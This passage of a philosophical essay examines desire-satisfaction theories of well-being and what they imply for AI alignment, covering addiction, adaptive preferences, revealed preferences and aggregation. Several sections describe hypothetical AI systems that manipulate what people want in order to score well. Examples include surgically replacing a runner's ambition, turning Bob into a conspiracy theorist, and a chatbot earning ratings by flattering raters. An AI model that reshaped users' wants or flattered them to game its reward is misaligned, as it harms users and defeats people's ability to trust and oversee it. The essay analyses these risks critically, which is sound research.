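Suppose the man's desire for the pie has a strength of 8. Over the following day he will also want not to feel ill, with a strength of 10, and to go on a walk he has planned, with a strength of 6. Eating the pie scores 8 − 10 − 6 = −8, and leaving it scores −8 + 10 + 6 = 8. The theory therefore implies that he should leave the pie, based on wants he actually has or will have.

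This is a good defence of a theory of well-being, but not of granting requests. Granting the man's request would make him ill, whereas a machine that followed Heathwood's sum would consider what he would want tomorrow and might refuse him the pie for the sake of those later wants. Desire theory can therefore support a good deal of interference, because a person's wants can determine what is good for them even if someone else works out how to satisfy those wants. In this case, the machine can easily avoid the conflict by mentioning the allergy, since the man will probably then lose interest in the pie.

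Adding up wants over time is also difficult because wants change. Heathwood considers a man who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but strongly dislikes the idea when the day comes. It seems right to let him stay at home, however long he held the old want. Heathwood's 2005 theory gives this result because satisfying a want counts only if the person has that want when the thing wanted happens. But if the man will regret for years that he never jumped, perhaps pressing him to go would have done him good. A machine with a standing instruction from the younger man would need a rule for which want to follow, and the instruction does not supply one.

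Advertising raises a similar difficulty. Heathwood imagines a sleepless viewer who watches television commercials all night and ends up badly wanting a vacuum-powered haircutting device. If the desire has gone by the time the device arrives, then on his theory no want was fulfilled and the buyer gained nothing. If the buyer couldn't afford the device, buying it was bad overall. But if the buyer can afford it and goes on enjoying it, Heathwood thinks the purchase was a benefit, even if the commercial was objectionable.

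### Addiction and wants about a whole life

Parfit's imaginary drug is a more serious challenge to adding up fulfilled desires. It gives no pleasure but creates an intense, easily satisfied desire every morning. Considering the long-term consequences does not help, because the supply never runs out and the injections have no bad effects. The addict may often wish to be free of the habit, but a strong desire fulfilled every day for decades can outweigh that wish.

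Parfit's own solution was to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole. Most people, thinking about their whole lives, do not want to become addicts. But some people live in the moment and never form global preferences, and animals presumably can't. Plant gives the example of a dog. If well-being depends only on global preferences, then setting fire to the dog does not make it worse off, since it has none. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Heathwood cites, question why a global preference should always override a more particular one.

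Plant also argues that wants about one's whole life are the same thing as judgements about how well it is going. If people have complete authority over those judgements, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding to judge it perfect. A defender could require the judgement to be well informed and free from manipulation, but an informed and independent person could still decide that their life was perfect because Paris is the capital of France. To rule this out, the defender would have to say which reasons count, so people would no longer have complete authority over the judgement.

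Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates two senses of "want". In the first, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the second, they want only what attracts them. Suppose a man gives up an afternoon's walk to sit with a depressed friend. In the first sense he wants to visit the friend, because he chooses to go. In the second sense he wants the walk, and he may go to his friend reluctantly. Heathwood thinks that only wants in the second sense matter for well-being. If Parfit's addict reaches for the syringe each morning without any enthusiasm, fulfilling that want does not improve the addict's life.

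But Parfit does not say whether the drug attracts the addict. Heathwood accepts that if it does, and it has no bad effects, the addict is better off for having it. He adds that "addiction" is then a misleading word, because real addictions damage people's health, work and relationships. On his view, supplying such a drug is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby. Some readers will find this hard to accept, particularly if the addict wishes never to have taken the drug. But it is not obvious why a harmless craving that people enjoy satisfying should count for less than a taste for coffee.

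Actual smokers are somewhere between these two versions of the addict. Heathwood describes a man who gives up cigarettes and spends a month craving them almost constantly. At every moment he does what he has chosen to do, so a theory based on choice implies that he is having a good month, though he would say it was awful. A theory based on attraction implies that the month is bad for him, and explains giving up as a sacrifice for the sake of later wants. Heathwood adds that if the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. A machine deciding whether to bring cigarettes to a smoker who wants to quit would face the same uncertainty, because the right answer depends partly on how long the smoker will live.

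### Pointless wants

John Rawls imagined a clever man whose only aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He isn't mistaken about the facts, and he enjoys the work. Desire theory implies that his life is going very well.

Heathwood accepts this. He suggests that we feel sorry for the grass counter because we judge lives on several scales, including achievement, excellence and well-being. The man's life scores badly on the first two, but taking away his notebook and sending him to study mathematics would probably harm him. Heathwood makes the same point about two equally contented brothers in a dentist's waiting room, one listening to Muzak and the other to Mozart. The brother listening to Mozart has better taste, but it is hard to see why he must be better off.

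He treats wicked desires similarly. A terrorist who wants children to suffer, and makes them suffer, may be doing well himself. That is part of what makes the case so outrageous, but it gives nobody a reason to let him continue.

The reply is convincing for a philosopher who has other values to appeal to, but a machine whose only objective was to fulfil wants would have none. It could not rank a world of scientists and musicians above a world of contented grass counters unless enough people wanted it to. Someone who dislikes this result could add other values to the objective. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* discusses theories of this kind, in which getting something benefits a person only if the person wants it and it is worth having. The designers would then have to decide which things are worth having, a decision they had hoped to avoid by deferring to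 people's wants.

Even so, Heathwood thinks that the simple theory he defended in 2005 is probably false, because of another of Parfit's examples. You meet a stranger with a disease that doctors believe is fatal, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. You never meet again. Years later, without your knowing, the stranger recovers. Your want has come true, but it seems odd to say that your life has gone better. Heathwood's solution is to count only the fulfilled wants that people are aware of. Critics reply that a person whose spouse has a secret affair is harmed, as the deceived businessman seemed to be. A machine that counts unnoticed fulfilment might work mostly on distant matters that people once wished for and never heard of again, while one that counts only noticed fulfilment has less reason to help with anything that people would not find out about.

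### Predicting satisfaction

When people want something partly because they expect it to make them happy, psychologists can check whether it does. In 2003 Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert published a study of first-year students at an American university that assigned them by lottery to one of twelve residential houses. The students cared a great deal about the result. Before the draw, they predicted how happy they would be in each house, and the researchers later asked how happy they were. Because the draw was random, the happier students could not have chosen the better houses.

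The students had expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one. A year later, the two groups were almost equally happy. When asked directly what makes people happy, the students correctly said that social life mattered more than buildings. But they had based their predictions mostly on physical features such as location, which differed a lot between houses, and gave little weight to social life, which differed much less. A second experiment suggested that people concentrate on whatever distinguishes their options, even when something the options share matters more.

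Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, call the general pattern the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect one's feelings. People think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover, especially from bad events. But people are generally very good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, and much worse at predicting how strongly, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025).

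The housing study reproduced the impact bias outside the laboratory, but it covered a single university, and psychologists disagree about how large the bias is. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argued that some of it comes from the way researchers ask the question. A student who is asked how happy she will be in a house may predict her feelings about the house. A year later, she reports how she feels in general, perhaps during exams. Comparing the two answers makes an accurate forecast look exaggerated. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out many contrary studies and miscoded others. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine's group answered that their findings held whichever disputed results they removed or recoded. In later studies of an election, an exam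 grade and a loss of money, people predicted quite accurately how strongly they would feel about the event itself, but overestimated how often they would feel that way and how much it would affect their general mood.

People make a milder version of the same error with large purchases. Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer, economists at the University of Basel, compared home buyers' predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what they reported five years later. OrthoAtlanta's *Happiness From Home Buying Is Often Fleeting, Study Shows*, a news report on the study, gives the sample as 800 German adults. Moving into a home of their own was associated with higher satisfaction, but in the long run the gain was smaller than buyers had expected.

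Some things people want do make a lasting difference. Lindqvist, Cesarini and Östling compared people who had won large lottery prizes with similar people who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. So whether the winners were right to want the money depends partly on whether they wanted to feel happier or to have a life they could approve of.

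This is also why mispredicted happiness does not refute desire theory. A student who wanted a house by the river and got one has what she wanted. If she also wanted the house to make her happier and it didn't, that second want was not satisfied. The housing study tested only whether wants of the second kind were satisfied.

### Choices that people did not make

People can also be wrong about what they have already chosen. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden demonstrated this in 2005 with 120 volunteers. Each volunteer saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. The volunteer then received that photograph and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the volunteer the rejected photograph instead.

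Volunteers noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. In the other trials, volunteers explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

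The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half of the swaps between the most different pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam. Other laboratories have reproduced the effect with other materials, though the share of people who notice varies widely. In a follow-up with faces, volunteers who had received the wrong photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

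This does not show that people have no real preferences. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes a few seconds and has no consequences, and somebody who misses a swap may simply trust the experimenter. Almost everyone would notice a swap in a choice as important as that of a spouse. The volunteers' explanations are more worrying for a designer, because a machine that tried to find the want behind a request would ask people why they wanted the thing, as a sensible helper would ask Fred. Johansson's results suggest that people may answer sincerely and fluently even when their answer cannot be the real reason.

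### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades studying a gap between wanting and liking in the brain. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved while surrounded by food if the researchers had not fed them. But when given sugar solution by mouth, they licked their lips as much as normal rats do, so they seemed to enjoy sweetness without being motivated to seek it.

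Wanting can also increase without an increase in liking. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food but show no sign of enjoying it more. In a 2013 experiment, Berridge and Mike Robinson squirted disgustingly salty water into rats' mouths whenever a metal lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never found the salty water pleasant.

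Many laboratories have repeated the central findings in animals, but the evidence from people is less consistent. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease develop compulsive gambling, which fits Berridge's account. But in a 2019 study of 27 people, a drug that raised dopamine increased their pleasure in music and a drug that blocked dopamine reduced it, so the systems for wanting and pleasure may not be so separate in humans. Berridge also uses "wanting" narrowly, to mean the pull of a reward or of a cue for one. A desire to finish a degree or see one's grandchildren grow up also involves planning and judgement.

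Heathwood suggests that desire theorists could use Berridge's distinction and count only the wants that involve liking. This would help with Parfit's addict, but it would be harder to apply to a real person's request, because people can ask for what they crave as urgently as for anything else they want. For example, a smoker who says "I need a cigarette" may or may not enjoy it, and the request doesn't show which.

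### Watching choices instead of asking

If people describe their wants badly, a machine could ignore what they say and rely on revealed preferences, the wants it infers from what they do. Much AI research has taken this approach. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They judged that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79 per cent never defined or described values. They trace the use of preferences as a stand-in to the theory of revealed preference.

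But a choice depends on beliefs as well as wants. Suppose an observer sees Fred take box A and does not know what he believes. Fred thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is in A, and he values the diamond at 10:

value of a box to Fred = chance that it holds the diamond × value of the diamond to him

Box A is then worth 9 to Fred and box B is worth 1, so he takes A. A second man thinks the diamond carries a curse. He values it at −10 and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is in B. For him, A is worth −1 and B is worth −9, so he takes A too. The two men have opposite wants but make the same choice. The observer makes a worse mistake if he assumes that both men know where the diamond is, because Fred then seems to want an empty box.

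More observations can help, as when Fred opens the box and groans. But each inference depends on an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, and these assumptions are often false. A man may buy the same newspaper every day out of habit, or take a job because it is the only one in town. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that circumstances and trade-offs limit what people can choose, so their actions may not match their values. She also cites an experimental study in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

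Choices driven by duty or politeness are misleading too. In one of Heathwood's examples, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full so that the other can have it. An observer judging only by behaviour would conclude that the generous friend did not much want the pizza. Choices are also a strange measure of how strong wants are. Heathwood borrows the example of Lois, who visits a museum and hears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would give almost anything to avoid this, so judged by her choices, her desire is enormous. But she knows it will not happen, and satisfying the desire does not make her day any better.

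A machine could watch what people do as well as listen to what they say. If the two didn't match, it would at least have a reason to ask more questions, since either could be misleading.

### Whether anyone else would choose better

Evidence that people misjudge their own wants does not by itself show that somebody wiser should choose for them, because other people make the same mistakes. In *From wealth to well-being*, Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009) asked Americans to predict how happy people were at different levels of income. They greatly underestimated life satisfaction at low incomes. They made this mistake about other people's lives as well as their own, so an official drawn from the same population would probably make it too. The official would also know less about each person's circumstances and might have interests of their own.

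Some evidence supports the other side. In a 2009 study by Gilbert and his colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. Their predictions were more accurate when they learned how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they read his profile and saw his photograph. Most of the women expected the opposite. A machine with reports from millions of students, home buyers and smokers might well predict people's satisfaction better than they can themselves.

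Better predictions would not require the machine to make the decision itself. It could tell a student that previous residents of the two houses were equally happy, and she could still choose the one by the river because she likes rivers. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should go no further than this. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people are bad at working out what their friends would want and too ready to meddle in their lives. Yudkowsky does not think the same rule suits a machine that could grant any wish. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was deadly, then granted it because he angrily told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would not call that helping him.

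That exception is strongest when the wish can't be undone and rests on a mistake that Fred refuses to examine. It doesn't justify interfering with the grass counter. He understands what he is doing, knows what else he could do with his talents, and likes counting. No fact the machine could tell him would change his mind, so if it stopped him, it would be acting on someone else's idea of a good life.

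## Wants shaped by circumstances or by the machine

The grass counter chose his pastime when other careers were open to him. Suppose he had once wanted to be a mathematician, but every university turned him away, and he slowly lost interest in mathematics and came to love counting grass. His want would be just as strong, and according to desire theory, fulfilling it would make his life just as good. But many people would now doubt that he was doing well, because he seems to have stopped wanting mathematics only when he could not have it. A want that has shrunk or shifted to fit what a person can get is called an adaptive preference.

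### Sour grapes

*Sour grapes* (Elster, 1982) takes its title from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's wants are all that matter, keeping it away from the grapes does it no harm, since it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them because they were out of reach, so its lack of interest is a poor reason to keep them out of reach.

He tests utilitarianism on the Industrial Revolution in Britain. Suppose industry made people richer but raised their hopes even faster. In invented numbers, a town's total satisfaction might be 100 before the factories came, 80 afterwards, and 50 if people had to return to the old life with their new ambitions. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must call industrialisation a mistake, because total satisfaction fell. A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings cannot say whether it was a mistake, because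 people preferred the old life before the change and prefer the new one after it.

Elster finds both results unacceptable. He argues that people become more autonomous when they escape wants shaped by narrow circumstances, and that this can be worth some frustration. Otherwise, he says, a government could solve its social problems with tranquillisers. He concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of promotion, which a utilitarian could reasonably discount. He also concedes that he cannot define an autonomous want.

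He does offer three partial tests. The first is whether the change in wants can be reversed. If a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer it, he may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have resigned himself to it. Sending him back to the farm would help to show which, because resignation would probably reverse and learning would not. Addiction can be irreversible too, though, so a lasting want is not always a sign of learning. The second test is whether people could have done otherwise. If a woman wants to stay in her village and knows that she could leave, she has not just resigned herself to having no choice. The third is whether losing some options changes how people rank the ones that remain. A free man might think it better to be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. If he reverses that ranking once he is a prisoner, the camp has probably distorted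 his wants.

None of this is a criticism of people who deliberately learn to want less. A Stoic who trains herself to enjoy a simple life knows she is changing her wants, and Elster thinks she will tend to find more good in what she has, whereas the fox belittles what it cannot have.

### Poverty and low expectations

The economist Amartya Sen argued that happiness and fulfilled wants are bad measures of how well poor people live, because they often learn to expect little. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, even though the widows were generally worse off. A machine that sent doctors wherever people asked for them would have sent nearly all of them to the men.

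The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme encouraged them to compare their situation with other people's. Nussbaum concluded that a government should secure certain things for everyone, whether or not people have learned to ask for them.

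But outsiders can easily misread people in this position. A woman who eats less than her husband may believe that she deserves less. Or she may want more food but have decided not to ask, because she depends on him for her home. The philosopher Uma Narayan wrote that women who comply with restrictive customs are often knowingly making a bargain of this kind. An aid worker who assumes that such a woman's wants are damaged may try to change her mind rather than help her get what she needs, an income of her own.

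Serene Khader developed this criticism in a 2011 book on women's empowerment. She thinks some wants are troubling adaptations to bad conditions, because they conflict with a person's basic flourishing and the person would probably give them up in better conditions. But she denies that people with such wants generally lack autonomy, and she asks aid workers to discuss their suspicions with the people concerned. Elizabeth Barnes raised a similar worry about disability. Many disabled people say their lives go well. If an outsider may dismiss this as adaptation, nothing disabled people say about their own lives could count as evidence against the outsider's view.

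Sen and Nussbaum give good reasons not to assume that people who don't complain are content, and Khader and Barnes give good reasons not to treat people's contentment as a sign that something is wrong. A helper can respect both concerns by giving people more options first. If the women have clean water and money of their own, and have seen how others live, their answers are much better evidence of what they want. Elster considers letting people try alternatives without committing to them, but warns against taking this too far. People who had spent every other year of their childhood in the countryside would know more when choosing between town and country, but they might have less character of their own.

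### Changing the want instead of the world

Poverty shrinks people's wants without anyone planning it, but a machine built to fulfil as many wants as possible might shrink them on purpose. Suppose a runner's strongest want, with a strength of 10, is to win an Olympic medal. Even with the machine's help, she has a 30 per cent chance, because other runners want medals too.

expected score = strength of the want × chance of fulfilling it

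The medal scores 10 × 0.3 = 3. Suppose the machine can operate on her brain and replace this want with an equally strong want to lie still. It can fulfil the new want with certainty, so the score is 10 × 1 = 10. If frustrated wants count against the total, as they do in Heathwood's version of the theory, the medal scores 3 − 7 = −4 and the case for the operation is stronger. The formula also doesn't limit the strength of the new want, so the machine could raise the score further by making this want stronger than any a person has ever had.

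Muehlhauser and Helm predict this outcome for a machine that maximises the satisfaction of desires, for two reasons. First, people's preferences are often incoherent. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will always prefer some other drink to the one he has, so it may be easier to change him than to please him. Second, people's wants conflict, as the runners' do, and the conflict disappears if everybody wants to lie on the ground.

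The runner would presumably be horrified by the plan, and her want to keep her present ambitions counts too. But if a want counts only while she has it, her horror counts only until the operation removes it. Suppose her horror subtracts 50 points, and each day after the operation scores 10 instead of 3. The extra 7 points a day make up for the loss by the eighth day.

In 1999 the philosopher Richard Arneson used a gentler version of this problem against desire theory. If a good life means getting what you want, you can improve yours by learning to want things that are easy to get, and a parent could do a child a favour by discouraging ambition. This seems to reverse the usual order, in which people try to work out what is worth wanting before they ask how likely they are to get it. A desire theorist can answer that modest wants are often wise, and that giving someone a new want can be a kindness,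 as Heathwood argued in comparing Parfit's drug to a new hobby. But a new hobby normally adds to a person's wants, while the operation removes the one the runner cares about most.

One way to resist the operation is to give more weight to wants that people have had for a long time. Mariqueo-Russell (2023) proposes this for other reasons in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than a writer, on the day she finishes her book, wants to have finished it. If only strength at that moment counts, shouting benefits the driver more than finishing the book benefits the writer. On Mariqueo-Russell's view, a want's importance depends on both its average strength and how long it lasts. This would stop a machine from scoring well by stirring up brief cravings. But a want to lie still could last for fifty years without weakening,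 and this view would then give it great weight.

Another philosopher, Christoph Fehige, rejected the idea that creating a want and then satisfying it does any good. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to believe we have done her a favour. Fehige concluded that a satisfied want is worth no more than no want, and that only frustrated wants matter. He wrote that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

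His view removes the reward for creating new wants but keeps a reward for erasing old ones. The runner's hope of a medal now scores −7, because there is a 70 per cent chance of frustrating a want of strength 10. After the operation she has no frustrated wants, so she scores 0, and the machine should still operate. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep counting her old want after she has lost it. The operation would then score −10. But the same rule would make the machine keep trying to satisfy wants that people had outgrown, such as a seven-year-old's wish to be a pirate.

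Fehige's view is also very pessimistic. It implies that a life in which every want is satisfied is no better than never having existed, and that a life with even one frustrated want is worse than never having existed. The view faces Smart's objection to minimising suffering, because it ranks an empty world above any world that contains disappointment.

### Whose wants should score the outcome

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the technical debate about these problems its formal language. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function, a rule that scores what the machine does. In their model, a person can be in different "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The machine's actions can change the person's state. The same action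 may score well under one state's function and badly under another's, and the mathematics does not determine which score to use.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the machine shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first one scores minus 100 by his old wants, and each later one scores plus 100 by his new wants. If the machine scores every moment by Bob's wants at that moment, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. They also prove a more general result for a person who has only two possible sets of wants and cannot go back after the machine changes them. A machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person would score higher on average in the long run than the machine could achieve without the change. The runner's eight days are an example of this.

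They compare eight ways of choosing the wants that count, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Wants that score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's wants at each moment | The machine gains by moving people towards wants that score well |
| The person's wants at the end | The machine can do anything that the person will approve of afterwards |
| The person's wants at the start | The machine holds people to views they might have outgrown |
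| The wants the person would have developed without the machine | The machine gets no credit for helping people to develop further |
| The person's wants at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only permitted action |
| The person's wants right now, with no regard to the future | Quick tricks still pay |
| One privileged set of wants, such as what the person would want after reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |
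| Every set of wants the person might come to have, none of which may do worse than if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only permitted action |

Using the wants people start with, as Hibbard's repaired machine does, prevents the operation on the runner, whose present self gives lying still a score of 0. It also makes it hard for people to change for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers train it on the preferences of a new patient, Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking when he arrives, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them. Asking him again every year might not help, since by then the chatbot may have reinforced his views.

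Acting on people's starting wants can also lead them into lives they come to hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A machine that acted on his original ambition would urge him to take up poetry and then keep him at it, however miserable he was.

Using people's final wants makes some sense because hindsight is often wiser, but it rewards manipulation more directly than any other rule. Bob ends up a convinced conspiracy theorist who is grateful for every video. Carroll and colleagues point out that a common method of training chatbots partly resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can earn a high rating by persuading or flattering the rater.

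Shortening the machine's planning period prevents some kinds of manipulation but not others. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist produces a reward only after three steps, so a machine that plans one step ahead would not do it. But the same machine would show people misleading headlines, because it would count the click and ignore the resulting loss of trust. A longer planning period fixes the headline problem but gives the machine a reason to manipulate Bob again.

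The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values will change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to have children, but it is less useful when a machine can choose the later self's values. If the runner's present and future selves have equal weight, lying still scores an average of 5 and the medal only 3. Giving her future self a weight of just 10 per cent would reduce the score for lying still to 1, but the machine could then raise the strength of the new want to 100, which would bring the score up to 10.

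### Limits on influence

Almost any help influences what people want, so the simplest rule, which would forbid the machine to do this, would rule out almost all help. Part of a piano teacher's job is to change what pupils want to play. If the machine tells the nurse who is choosing between two jobs that one of the hospitals is about to close, she will stop wanting to work there. If it doesn't tell her, she will go on wanting a job that she would have turned down had she known.

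A ban on influence also requires a comparison, because Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference between how a person's wants develop with the machine and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. They accept that this difference is hard to measure in practice. If a child has talked to an AI tutor since the age of five, nobody knows what the child would have wanted otherwise.

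Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal allows influence only if the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction under every set of wants they could come to have. A machine could then warn someone about a gas leak, since the person would presumably be glad of the warning whatever they came to want. But if the person would object under even one possible set of wants, the machine could not act. It could not show Bob any conspiracy theories, and if he already believes them it could not withhold them either, unless withholding them counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between a machine that will often do nothing and a machine that relies on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

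Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that designers must make such judgements, and try to state them openly. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through experience, tools and other people, so a machine that people use constantly will shape their preferences whatever its designers intend. Their machine would estimate a person's well-being and try to improve it within five limits:

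- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when looking back on it.
- The machine should change the person's wants only so far and so fast.
- It should not add to factual errors in the beliefs behind those wants.
- The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

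The limit on change works like a budget. At each moment the designers estimate the distance between the wants that the person has with the machine and the wants that the person would have had under some comparison. They add up these distances over time:

total influence = sum of the distances at every moment ≤ the permitted budget

There is a separate cap on the distance at any one moment, so that the machine cannot spend the whole budget overnight.

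The operation on the runner is a hard test for these limits. Afterwards she wants only one thing, so she has no inner conflict. She endorses the operation when she looks back, and she need not believe anything false. The rule about keeping options open protects her while the machine is unsure what she wants, but after the operation it can be quite sure. Most of her protection therefore has to come from the budget, and the designers must pick its size.

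A budget small enough to forbid the operation might also stop a gifted teacher from turning a bored pupil into a chemist. Kanwal and Tran answer that designers can vary the comparison, for example by comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also admit that comparing the machine with no intervention works badly if a person's wants already reflect discrimination or addiction, because the budget would then limit attempts to undo the damage. For the Indian widows, a strict limit on influence would help to preserve their low expectations. *Constructive Alignment* offers a framework but does not specify how to measure the distances or how large the budget should be.

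### Assistants that hold people to their past

Lock-in can happen without any machine trying to cause it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values. As circumstances change, so do the values that would serve people best. People learn from experience and from their friends, but the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate, which always lags slightly behind their current values.

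For one person in steadily changing circumstances, they derive how far the person's values trail behind:

lag = speed of change × (pull + update rate) ÷ (update rate × learning rate)

The pull is the assistant's influence on the person, the update rate is how quickly the assistant revises its estimate, and the learning rate is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the paper's default figures of 0.002 for the speed of change, 0.1 for the update rate and 0.05 for the learning rate, the person's lag is 0.04 when the assistant has no pull. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. If the assistant with a pull of 0.5 updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.08.

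Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change. People with a weak assistant recovered quickly, while people with a strong one stayed badly adapted. They kept using the assistant heavily because, in the model, people trust an assistant that agrees with them, as theirs did. Flattery makes recovery harder because it hides the gap between what people now value and what the assistant assumes they value.

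These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real users. The most questionable assumption is that people do better the closer their values come to those their circumstances favour. The model would count a widow who has learned to expect nothing as well adapted, but not someone campaigning against the custom that keeps her poor. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social pressure can be a moral duty, but nobody in the simulation scores higher for it. The simulation gives good reason for an assistant to keep its picture of a person up to date, though it cannot show which changes in that person are improvements.

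### Telling help from manipulation

Changing the story about Bob can reverse people's verdict on it, even if every number stays the same. In another version, Bob dreads swimming lessons, takes one because the machine insists, and then loves swimming for the rest of his life. Carroll and colleagues infer that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to show whether influence was legitimate. Something about how the change came about has to matter as well.

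*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgements shift over time, reaches a similar conclusion. If people change their answers because they are still working out what they think, the paper recommends following the later answers or waiting until their views have settled. If the answers vary at random, a developer should filter out the variation. Either process could produce the same sequence of answers, so a developer has to find out why the answers changed.

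*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, does not count a change of values as distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. It also does not count cases where the AI helps a user put into words a value they already held. These criteria fit ordinary cases well. A woman who talks through her career with a chatbot and realises that she cares more about teaching than about money has not been manipulated. But the runner would also feel that her want to lie still was her own, and a very persuasive machine could lead people through what felt like careful reflection.

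Another approach is to judge a machine's methods. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, deducts five points if an assistant directly presses users to abandon a value they have stated, and three for subtler steering, such as raising counterarguments that nobody asked for. In a separate section on misinformation, an assistant loses seven points for saying nothing about a factual mistake. Together, these rules favor assistants that correct users' factual mistakes without trying to change their values.

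That is a reasonable division of labour, but facts and values are often hard to separate. Suppose a man says that he sees nothing wrong with catching fish for fun because fish have no nerves. The assistant ought to correct him, but the correction also gives him a reason to change his values, which he didn't ask for. The assistant can at least do this openly, by telling him what biologists know and letting him decide what follows. An assistant that chose its facts to turn him against fishing could be manipulating him even if everything it said was true.

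A machine could also ask people before it changes them. Asking would protect the runner, who would refuse, and let the reluctant swimmer consider a lesson. But consent means less when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. L. A. Paul, a philosopher whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. People who have never had a child cannot fully know what they would want as parents, whether they choose to have one or not.

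## Adding up the wants of many people

Even an AI that knew exactly what everyone wanted, and never tampered with those wants, would often have to disappoint somebody. Two runners cannot both win a race, and a village with money for one new building cannot have both a clinic and a school. Utilitarians would settle such conflicts by adding up everyone's wants.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, who gave preference autonomy its name, also gave the best-known argument for adding. It is a theorem that he first published in 1955. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, derives it from three assumptions:

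- Each person's preferences are consistent in the way that expected utility theory requires. This is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances.
- An observer who judges what is best for the whole group has moral preferences that are consistent in the same way.
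- If at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the observer prefers A. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

From these he proves that the observer must score every outcome by a weighted sum:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, where every *a* is greater than zero

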